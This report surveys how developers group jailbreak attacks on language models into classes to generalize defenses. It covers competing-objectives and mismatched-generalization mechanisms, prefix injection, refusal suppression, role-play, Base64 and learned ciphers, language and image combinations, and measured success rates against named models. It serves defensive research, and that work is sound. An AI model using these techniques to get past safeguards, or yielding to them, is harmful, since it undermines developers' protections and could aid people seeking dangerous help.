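# How to define an attack class when generalizing defenses for language models

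## What an attack class is for, and four ways to draw one

An attack class is a set of attacks on a language model that a developer treats as one kind when defending against them. Developers need one when someone gets past a model's safeguards and the developer must decide whether to fix only the input that worked or similar inputs too. The broader fix is better, but it requires a definition of "similar," and researchers have at least four.

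Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, and some of what they learn would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers use safety training to try to make a model withhold that information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main form of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct inputs meant to make the model fail and then train it to handle them. People still keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse.

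Developers of hosted models therefore usually add safety classifiers as well. A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that reads inputs, outputs or activations (the numerical states inside a model as it processes text) and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests they block. Some of this blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company chose to block so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

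The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as obtaining the prohibited help. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a transformation τ that turns a plain harmful request P into an attack τ(P). The model L answers, and a judge J (a person or another model) gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rate is the average of those scores.

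Changing any of these parts can change the measured success rate. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 272 studies and adds experiments of its own. In one, changing only the helper model that drafts one kind of attack raised success against the same target from 27% to 61%. In another, showing one automated judge the original request instead of the disguised one changed the measured success rate on the same saved answers by 71 to 87 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of a fix is therefore of little use unless everything else stays the same.

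### Why patching single prompts falls short

Blocking an individual prompt works only against that prompt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models with techniques from the public jailbreaking scene. They mostly avoided copying prompts word for word, because providers patch the widely circulated ones, but the underlying mechanisms still worked when rebuilt in new prompts. Their collection has 67 building blocks: 23 ways of carrying a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a claim of false authority, 17 transformations of the text or medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so a developer patching one combination per second would need over three years to patch them all.

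Safety classifiers have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a range of them on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts, and every one scored at least 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. The benchmark prompts may have been in the classifiers' training data, in which case the benchmark scores partly measure memorization.

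Developers need concrete examples of failure to train against, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting process a game of cat and mouse. The process does make progress, since many current models resist most of the older techniques the report lists. To make progress faster, a developer has to get more protection from each example by choosing a class of attacks that includes it and defending against the whole class.

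### A test for a grouping

Let C be a proposed class and S the sample of attacks from C that the developer uses to build the fix. Two sets remain for testing: the held-out members of C, which the developer keeps out of S, and the attacks outside C. For any set X of attacks, let a₀(X) be the attack success rate before the fix and a₁(X) the rate after it. The proportional cut is

r(X) = 1 − a₁(X) / a₀(X).

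The grouping is informative if the cut is large on held-out members and clearly smaller outside the class, with the false positive rate held equal. Here is an invented example:

| Attacks | Success before the fix | Success after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample S | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| Held-out members of C | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Attacks outside C | 55% | 44% | 20% |

The top row is weak evidence, since a list of blocked prompts could produce the same result. The gap between 80% and 20% is more informative. When a new attack appears, the developer can check whether it belongs to C to help predict whether the fix will hold.

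If success outside the class had also fallen by 80%, from 55% to 11%, the fix would be far better, but the grouping would be useless because membership in C would no longer predict how much the fix helps. If success on the held-out members had instead fallen only from 50% to 40%, the fix would have generalized little beyond its sample. Either C was too wide or the fix was too shallow, and we couldn't tell which from these numbers alone.

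*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides an example of the flat result. Its defense selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Trained on three families of harmful input (plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and strings found by automated search), it rejected 96.6% of attacks on average. Trained on the plain requests alone, it rejected 96.4%. Over-refusal rates were also similar, at 10.1% and 10.3%. How informative a grouping is depends on the defense, so although the division into three families predicts almost nothing for this one, it could matter a great deal for another.

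Elsewhere the attack family matters a lot. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one safety classifier against two families. A genetic search, which breeds prompts by mutation and selection, succeeded in 3% of attempts, while attacks driven by a language model succeeded in 19%. The genetic search did worse even though it tried a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the language-model attacks. Anyone who tested only the genetic search would have reported that the classifier stopped nearly all attacks.

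The false positive condition is there because a filter that blocks every input gets a 100% cut in every row. A developer can also improve all three rows by lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks, but this blocks more harmless requests too. The cuts from two fixes can be compared fairly only when both fixes block the same share of harmless requests.

Averages over a class can also mislead. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, attacks that rewrite the prompt had an edge of 2.3 percentage points on models reachable only through their public interface, but leaving out one method turned that into a deficit of 1.7. Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. One small model in the same study gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but to only 25%, on average, after attacks had rewritten them, partly because it could not understand the rewritten versions.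 Dividing by the success rate before the fix partly corrects for this, since an attack the model cannot understand fails both before and after the fix.

### One attack, four classes

A user who wants malware might write the request in a cipher and place it inside a role-play in which the model is to stay in character. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* that modern jailbreaks increasingly combine several strategies. Which class the malware attack belongs to depends on the property used to sort attacks.

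Sorting by harm puts this attack in the same class as every other attempt to get malware, including plain requests with no disguise. The cipher and the role-play don't affect the class. Anthropic drew classes this way in July 2026 when it divided the cybersecurity uses of its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Malware development is in the prohibited category.

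Sorting by the transformation applied to the input makes the imagined attack an encoding attack, one that rewrites a request in a form the model can read but its safeguards may not recognize. This groups it with other enciphered requests, whatever they ask for. The role-play complicates the sorting because it is a second transformation. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families of technique, including impersonation and obfuscation, and the attack fits both of these. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) requires each prompt to go into exactly one category so that benchmark counts are reproducible, while Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. Several labels seem the better choice for predicting transfer (how well a fix also stops attacks outside its sample). A fix for ciphers and a fix for role-play might each stop this attack, and a single label would point to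 only one of them.

Sorting by failure mechanism groups attacks by why the safeguards failed. An attack may have worked because safety training did not cover ciphers that the model had learned to read, or because the model's tendency to stay in character outweighed its training to refuse. If the first explanation is right, the attack may belong with requests in rare languages, which look nothing like it. Such explanations are easy to propose but hard to confirm. Hong and colleagues keep a separate list of model-side weaknesses. They say that the list can suggest where a defense will fail to transfer, but that its labels do not establish causes.

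The fourth grouping is by internal representation, which here means the pattern of activations inside the model. In this literature, "representation" can also mean the form of the input, such as a cipher or French, which this report covers under "transformation". Placing the imagined attack in this grouping requires running it through the model and checking whether the resulting activations lie near those of other role-plays, other ciphers or plain requests for malware.

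In the notation above, where an attack is τ(P), grouping by harm sorts attacks by P and grouping by transformation sorts them by τ. A developer can do both from the text alone. The other two groupings also depend on the model L, so the developer may have to redo them for each new model.

The same notation helps with a term that easily gets confused with an attack class. A universal jailbreak is one technique, one τ, that works across many prohibited requests P. Sources disagree on how many:

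- Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in one domain and to draw out detailed answers.
- Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains.
- Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, speaks of a method that very broadly bypasses safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.
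- Anthropic's draft severity scale of the following month makes breadth a matter of degree, one of four scores that add up to a rating.

Two reports that "no universal jailbreak was found" may therefore be about different things. Universality is how many requests one technique works on, so it differs from the width of an attack class, which is how many techniques one fix is supposed to block. A class can be very wide even if each jailbreak in it works on only a few requests.

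### An attacker who picks the next attack

In ordinary machine learning, a held-out test works because the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Attackers break this assumption by deliberately changing their attacks when a defense gets good at stopping them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12. They conclude that security cannot rely on "good faith" generalization, since real attacks will inevitably fall outside the distribution that the defender trained on.

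In the invented example, the fix left a 10% success rate on held-out members of the class. If ten different members each had an independent 10% chance, such an attacker could try all ten and get through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attacks in one class probably tend to fail together, which would make the real figure lower. But the attacker has the easier option of switching to an attack outside the class, which has a 44% chance of working on the first try. The value of the fix therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to switch.

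How attacks are selected from a class matters even when the attacker gets no feedback. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, and 63 of them, or about 6%, were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. An experienced tester then put together 500 combinations by hand from the same blocks, without tuning them to any one model, and 385 of those, or 77%, were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. Both sets came from the same class, yet for each model the share was more than ten times as high in the tester's set as in the random one. Neither search found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is a real difference between models, but the test left out adaptive attacks like those Nasr and colleagues used, which draw on knowledge of the defense or feedback from it.

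Image recognition researchers commonly avoid this problem by letting the attacker change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range. This limit defines the permitted attacks exactly, so a defender can aim at the worst case among them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have no comparable bound, because any text might work, and that no common standard settles which prompts or transformations count as valid or new. Two careful teams can therefore disagree about whether a successful attack belongs to the class, and they will then report different reductions in attack success for the same fix.

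## Grouping by failure mechanism

A fix that addresses why one attack worked should also stop other attacks that worked for the same reason. A developer can see the input and the answer, but to group attacks this way, they have to work out what went wrong in between.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that later taxonomies keep coming back to: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

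### Two explanations and the fixes they suggest

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A competing-objectives attack makes these aims conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the user dictates a harmless-looking opening for the answer. The model uses it because training penalized refusing harmless instructions. It then tends to keep answering, because a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening in ordinary text. In refusal suppression, the user sets writing rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

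Mismatched generalization occurs when a model learns an ability in pretraining but safety training doesn't teach it when to refuse to use that ability. This happens because pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of text, covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. Encoding attacks are the usual example. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as plain characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests and gave harmful answers to only 3%, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack, because safety training has more abilities to cover.

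The two mechanisms need different fixes. For mismatched generalization, the developer can extend safety training to the neglected kinds of input and use safeguards that can read whatever the model can read. Wei and colleagues call this "safety-capability parity" and note that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Competing objectives are harder to fix because the conflict is in the training objective. Even during safety training, developers commonly reward the model for staying close to its earlier behavior, so training always trades safety against something else. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require building in human values from pretraining onward, which is much more work than adding examples. A developer who mistakes competing objectives for mismatched generalization might keep adding examples and still encounter new variants of the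 attack.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recasts both explanations in terms of the domains of language that a model encountered in training. A developer could then check its own records to see whether safety training covered a given domain, instead of guessing from the attack. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training data.

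### How Wei and colleagues tested the idea

Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models, so they used the explanations to design attacks and checked whether they worked. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The developers had already used such requests to guide safety training, so the test was demanding. The researchers labeled the answers by hand.

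For some attacks, Wei and colleagues also changed only the ingredient they thought mattered. Prefix injection worked on 22% of the requests against GPT-4, but the rate dropped to 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, close to the 3% for plain requests. Refusal suppression worked on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The content of the instructions clearly matters, although with 32 requests the first comparison is only seven successes against two. The reason it matters is less certain. Any theory in which an agreeable opening makes a harmful answer more likely would predict the same drop, whether or not it involves competing objectives. Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation as indirect.

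Claude v1.3 provides something close to a test of a fix, because there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Here are some of the attacks, sorted by the explanation that Wei and colleagues give for each:

| Attack | Explanation | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most successful role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
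| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| A rule against long words | Competing objectives | 22% | 25% |
| A request for an encyclopedia article | Mismatched generalization | 38% | 0% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Distracting extra requests | Mismatched generalization | 44% | 47% |

If training against role-play had taught Claude to handle competing objectives in general, the first four rows would all be low. Two are at zero, but the rule against long words worked about as well on Claude as on GPT-4. Results for the mismatched-generalization attacks were similarly mixed. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came inside the role-play prompts, which suggests it had learned to reject the role-play format. This fix probably covered the class "role-play", which is much narrower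 than "competing objectives".

This evidence is limited because GPT-4 and Claude are different models, not one model before and after a fix, and the details of Claude's training are not public. But it is the closest the study comes to testing transfer within a mechanism, and it doesn't favor the two broad classes.

### Attacks with more than one mechanism

The strongest attacks in the study combined several techniques. One used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together, exploiting both failure mechanisms, and worked on 56% of the requests against GPT-4 and 66% against Claude. A longer combination worked on 94% and 81%, respectively. On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it worked on 93% and 87%.

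On Claude, the simpler combination worked on 21 of the 32 requests. Of its three parts, prefix injection alone worked on none, refusal suppression on 5 and Base64 on 12. The separate parts account for at most 17 requests, so the combination worked on at least four that no part worked on alone. A developer who tested each technique separately would have missed those requests.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed when an attacker combines them. It classifies this effect as mismatched generalization because safety training did not cover the combination. On that view, an attack built from two competing-objectives techniques would also count as mismatched generalization. The label then depends on whether we classify the attack by how each technique works or by why the model was unprepared for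 the combination.

Even attacks that look simple can exploit both mechanisms. Base64 worked on 34% of requests against GPT-4 when both the request and the answer were encoded, but on only 9% when just the request was encoded and 6% when just the answer was. Wei and colleagues think encoding the answer helps because the opening of an answer influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) likewise uses both mechanisms to explain multi-turn attacks, since following instructions across turns is part of being helpful and safety training contains little dialogue of this kind.

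A scheme that assigns one mechanism to each attack therefore drops part of the diagnosis for exactly the attacks that worked best.

### What decides membership in the newer taxonomies

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the taxonomy behind the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The taxonomy has four families: perturbation (small changes to spelling or wording), encoding abuse (encodings and structured formats), overt carriers (such as role-play or open instructions to ignore the rules), and composition and ordering (how the parts of a prompt fit together). The families are divided into eight categories, which are divided into 17 leaves, the narrowest classes.

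Labelers classify an attack by how the attacker manipulated a single prompt, using only what they can observe in that prompt. Every division has one written rule, and every leaf has a definition, an example and cues for what to include and exclude. Labelers put a mixed attack under its dominant mechanism and leave it out of the current taxonomy if no mechanism clearly dominates. This keeps the counts simple, but it may exclude some of the combinations that Wei and colleagues found most effective.

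Wei and colleagues used "mechanism" to mean what goes wrong in the model, but the MLCommons taxonomy uses it to mean what the attacker does to the prompt. Much of that taxonomy therefore groups attacks by transformation.

The coverage audit by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, comes closer to a grouping by cause. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and merged the duplicates, which left 2,521 groups of attacks. These went into a taxonomy of 507 leaves and then into a grid with four rows and six columns. The row is what the attacker wants: harmful output, control of the model's tools, private information or a disrupted service. The column is the layer of defense that the attack gets around:

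- the priority of some instructions over others
- alignment training
- input filters
- safeguards that cover only text
- the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources
- the model's internals

A column identifies which component the developer needs to repair, as a mechanism class should. But someone still has to judge which layer an attack bypassed, and for 333 of the 507 leaves, the leaf's place in the taxonomy determines its column.

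*Guarding the Guardrails* groups attacks into seven families by the main way a prompt gets past the safeguards, and one conversation can have several labels. It refines the scheme using a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model.

These schemes can classify the same attack differently. For example, automated search finds strings of characters that make a model comply with many different requests. Iyer and colleagues class these strings as obfuscation because they get past input filters, while the MLCommons taxonomy lists them under perturbation. In the red-teaming data, attacks that relied mainly on such strings are in a separate category for automatic attacks, outside the seven families. A developer deciding what else a fix for these strings should stop would therefore reach a different answer with each scheme.

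### How consistently people can assign attacks

In a test by Iyer and colleagues, two people who labeled the same 115 attacks chose the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time. Their kappa for the much finer choice among leaves was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, it chose the same row as the first in 94.5% of cases but the same cell in only 80.5%. Most of the disagreements were about the column. So it is fairly easy to agree on what an attacker wants (the row) but noticeably harder to agree on how the attack works (the column), which is the judgment that is supposed to guide the repair.

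The MLCommons taxonomy is designed so that labelers classify attacks consistently. MLCommons wants organizations to be able to justify their coverage to auditors and regulators, which is difficult if two labelers classify the same prompt differently. But strict rules can make labels consistent without identifying the right cause. Two people can agree every time that a prompt contains role-play and both be wrong about why it worked. The benchmark's high agreement score, 0.88 among nine reviewers, measures agreement on whether an answer was unsafe, not on how to classify an attack.

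The seven families seem hard to recover from the conversations. The researchers gave GPT-5 each conversation without the model's final answer and asked which techniques were likely to make the model comply. On average, it named 22% of the families the human labelers had recorded, or 26% when it also had the taxonomy. GPT-5 may be bad at this task, but either way a developer would have trouble sorting incoming attacks automatically.

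### Coverage and prediction

A classification scheme can cover every attack without predicting which attacks the same fix will stop. For example, sorting attacks alphabetically would give each one a class, but attacks in the same class wouldn't necessarily share a fix.

The audit mainly measures coverage, and it is useful for that. Its three main benchmarks together test at most 6 of the 24 cells. One covers four cells in the row for harmful output, and the other two cover the same two cells elsewhere in the grid. None of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues checked tests attacks meant to disrupt a service, such as those that run up a model's computing costs. But a taxonomy can achieve broad coverage by using very loose classes. Sixty of the leaves each hold ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, holds 126, and there is no evidence that one fix would stop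 them all. The taxonomy also has to keep growing, since roughly 18% of newly reported attacks extend it.

MLCommons kept revising its taxonomy until every attack it had collected fit exactly one leaf. This process guaranteed full coverage of that collection, but only within a deliberately narrow scope that excludes multi-turn conversations and attacks that switch languages.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates differed by attack category. It tested eight openly available models with 264 harmful requests, both plain and disguised. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Role-play and templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, got them 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct override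 instructions and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

The categories separate strong attacks from weak ones, but the families do so less well. One family includes both role-play and direct overrides, and another includes both structured wrappers and encoding tricks, so each combines one of the strongest categories with a weak one. The category figures are based on little data, because the analysis included only 11 attacks and a category's average may reflect just one or two of them.

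The automated judge adds more uncertainty. In a calibration exercise, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its error rates on the benchmark must be different, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of all answers in every category, and every reported rate is lower. The calibration answers may have been harder to judge. Large gaps between categories are probably real, but small gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

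The red-teaming challenge produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. In the table, "data poisoning" means planting material earlier in the same conversation, not tampering with training data.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants bad examples or false premises, or escalates gradually | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or sets a scene | 696 | 15.1% |
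| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or applies pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distracting or complex material | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model conflicting aims | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or a special mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 9.4% |

Plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time, and automatic attacks, a separate category, succeeded 23.5% of the time. The seven families had similar success rates, but individual techniques differed more. Goal conflict succeeded 11.9% of the time overall, while prefix injection, one of its techniques, succeeded 31.1% of the time. A family's rate also depends partly on which tasks the students used it for, because some tasks were easier than others. Getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, for example, worked 48% of the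 time.

The same researchers tested whether the taxonomy helps a judge model detect attacks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy added 13 correct detections and lost 2, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy had no effect.

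The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the seven families are good classes for a fix. Every conversation in the test was an attack, so the test couldn't measure false positives, and reading a long list of attack techniques may have made the judge more likely to flag any conversation. The taxonomy had also been refined using conversations from the same challenge, so the test had no truly held-out attacks. GPT-5 could still name only about a quarter of the families, so it can't have been relying heavily on identifying the mechanism correctly.

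The three projects provide evidence about coverage, attack strength and detection, but none of them built a fix on some members of a category and tested it on the others. The MLCommons benchmark compares the same model with and without an attack, the audit classifies attacks and benchmarks, and the detection test gives one judge the whole taxonomy at once.

### The case for mechanisms, and an objection

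The case for grouping by mechanism is strongest when the alternative is grouping by harm. A harm label stays the same whatever disguise the attacker uses, so it doesn't show which defense failed. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues make this argument for their taxonomy, and it seems right for diagnosis. Wei and colleagues also used the two original explanations to build attacks that outperformed the popular ones then circulating online, which would have been hard to do if the explanations were empty. That is evidence about which new attacks will work, but it doesn't necessarily show how widely a fix will generalize.

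The main objection is that labelers don't observe these mechanisms but infer them from the surface form of the prompt, and the same form can succeed or fail for different reasons. Encoding attacks did poorly in both the MLCommons benchmark and the Italian challenge. The models may have learned to refuse encoded requests, or they may have been unable to read them, a possibility Maple, Yucel and colleagues raise about their own results. If the models couldn't read the requests, a developer who credits safety training will be surprised when the next, more capable model is vulnerable, much as GPT-4 was vulnerable to Base64 where GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly was not.

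Defenders of mechanism grouping can reply that the label is only a starting hypothesis that simple experiments can check. One is to apply the same disguise to a harmless request. If the model can't answer, it probably didn't understand. If it understands but refuses, it is reacting to the disguise rather than the harm. Wei and colleagues ran such controls, which helped separate GPT-3.5 Turbo's confusion over complex inputs from Claude's blanket refusal of role-play. Another check is to remove the part of the attack thought to make it work, as they did with the agreeable opening.

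This is a good reply for a single attack on a single model, but it doesn't establish that two attacks share a cause, which a class requires. To establish that, a researcher needs either measurements of the model's activations or a fix that was developed against one attack and also stops the other.

The MLCommons taxonomy would suit the second kind of test. A developer could build a fix using attacks from one leaf, then test it on the other leaves of the same category and on other families, at the same false positive rate. Outsiders can't do this with the published results, because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret to stop developers from training on them and reports each attack category only as an average across models.

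## Grouping by input transformation: encoded and rewritten requests

A developer who can't tell why an attack worked can usually still see how it changed the request. If the attack used a cipher, the obvious class is every other way of disguising a request that the model can still read. With τ(P) again standing for the request P after a transformation τ, the class for a model L is

C(L) = {τ : τ is reversible, and L understands τ(P)}.

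"Reversible" refers to the meaning rather than the exact words, since a request translated into Welsh and back may come back worded differently. The second condition excludes ciphers that the model can't read, which are no use to an attacker. The condition also makes the class depend on the model, so the class can grow when a developer releases a more capable model, even if attackers invent nothing new.

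Some certified defenses limit how many characters an attacker may change. Such a limit would not describe this class, because a cipher can change every letter and leave the meaning intact.

### How many encodings there are

The simplest ciphers replace each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout the text. There are 26! ways to do this, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Some leave most letters unchanged and hardly disguise the text, but about 1.5 × 10²⁶ change every letter. A developer who listed a billion of those would cover about one in 150 quadrillion of them.

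Attackers can also apply several transformations in a row. With 20 transformations, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered chains of three different transformations, and 116,280 chains of four. Some chains are redundant, since two letter substitutions in a row are equivalent to one, and others produce text that the model can't read. But one of the 20 might be letter substitution in general, with every possible key, so 6,840 counts kinds of chain rather than individual chains.

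Listing known encodings therefore can't cover the class, but defending against it may still be possible. People solve newspaper cryptograms without a list of keys by looking for common letters and words, a method that works on almost any substitution if the text is long enough. Similarly, a fix could work on encodings that nobody has listed if it recovers the meaning of the request or makes the encoding irrelevant.

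Attack research has moved from known ciphers to new ones. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) found that models can learn randomly generated encodings during a conversation, and reported an 86.3% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The complexity of the encodings that worked depended on the model's ability, which fits the earlier finding that Base64 worked far better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that a learned cipher weakens or bypasses the safeguards of newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Composed attacks are also used against real systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and some of them combine several strategies.

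### Semantic equivalence as a definition

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines the class by semantic equivalence. Two inputs are semantically equivalent if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. Researchers can establish equivalence by specifying a transformation that reasonably preserves meaning, such as translation. They can also compare the inputs with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

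The formal version uses a link M, which pairs each input in one set with an equivalent input in another, such as English requests with their Welsh translations. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. A defense solves the problem for a class of links, such as all translations, if the system is M-link safe for every link M in the class.

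This definition requires only consistency. A model that complied with every harmful request in every language would meet it, because there would be no safe response to match, and so would a model that refused everything. The definition becomes useful once a model reliably refuses harmful requests in plain English. If every encoding in the class has a safe link to plain English, the model will refuse the encoded requests too.

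Chains of transformations need additional links. A safe link from English text to Welsh text and another from English text to English images don't cover Welsh text in an image. That also requires a link from Welsh text to Welsh images, or from English images to Welsh ones. The experiments by Broomfield and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice:

| Form of the request | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash |
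|---|---|---|
| English text | 10% | 3% |
| Welsh text | 24% | 0% |
| English in one image | 13% | 72% |
| Welsh in one image | 86% | 10% |

Nobody could have predicted the bottom row from the other three. On GPT-4o, the combination worked far better than either transformation alone, while on Gemini 1.5 Flash, translation made the image attack much weaker. The 86% may be too high, because the models tested properly understood an average of only 2.83% of instructions that combined an image with Welsh or Tamil, and an attack counted as successful if the judge scored any run above zero.

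Requiring only semantic equivalence leaves a very large problem, so Broomfield and colleagues propose a "weak" version with four criteria for attacks worth studying:

- **Semantic equivalence.** The attack changes the structure of the request and keeps its meaning. This excludes many competing-objectives attacks, which add new instructions.
- **Explainability.** People can describe what the attack does, as with "translate the request". This excludes the tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers.
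- **Cross-model transfer.** The attack works on several models, so researchers can study it on small open ones and a solution helps more developers.
- **Transfer between goals.** The attack works unchanged on a significant number of harmful requests, although it needn't be a fully universal jailbreak.

The criteria make research easier, since a team can build linked datasets and compare similar cases. But they exclude some attacks that a developer still has to stop, such as one that fails the third criterion because it works on only one company's model.

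The resulting class partly overlaps with mismatched generalization. It includes ciphers, translations and requests split over several messages. It leaves out attacks that ask for the kind of content found on a particular website, because those change what the user is asking for.

Broomfield and colleagues wrote 4,136 harmful instructions in six forms each and another 500 in 13 forms. Success rates averaged 21.0% for text attacks sent as one message and 24.1% for the same content spread over several messages. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, 8.3% worked only as one message, and the remaining half worked both ways. Two forms with similar average success rates can therefore succeed on different requests.

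### Training on particular encodings and languages

The most direct fix is to add encoded or translated requests to safety training. Languages are a useful test case because a developer can train on some and hold out others.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested standard training methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using harmful requests in many languages, and the results were uneven. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 21.7% to 17.1%. The rate fell from 12.7% to 3.8% in Arabic, but it stayed at about 95% in Swahili and rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. The Swahili rate is so far above the others that it may partly reflect a scoring problem, and Javanese improved slightly on a second benchmark. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would think the fine-tuning had worked in more languages than it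 did.

Adding examples can also make a model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained several smaller models on a stronger model's refusals. Jailbreak success rates rose in all of them, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the training data reduced or reversed the increase. On languages outside the training data, some models improved and others didn't, depending on the base model.

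Safety training based on meaning rather than on individual languages seems to generalize better. *LASA* (2026) applies safety training at the point inside the model where activations reflect a text's meaning more than its language. Average attack success on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 24.7% to 2.8%, with particularly strong gains in less common languages left out of training. On another model, attack success in Swahili was 13.0%, compared with roughly 50% under other methods. These results show good transfer across languages, but they don't establish that the model would represent the meaning of text in a random cipher at the same point.

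### Rewriting the request before checking it

Another approach is to undo the transformation first. Broomfield and colleagues built a defense called the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which works in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The protected model responds to the rewritten version.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original input.

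The defense rewrites an unfamiliar input into the form that safety training covered best. It needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle cover an encoding that the developer has never encountered. The rewriter must be able to interpret the input at least as well as the protected model can, so the researchers recommend using a model of equal or greater ability. In their tests, GPT-4o was both the rewriter and the protected model.

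| System | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails, an existing defense | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting defense | 6% | 17% |

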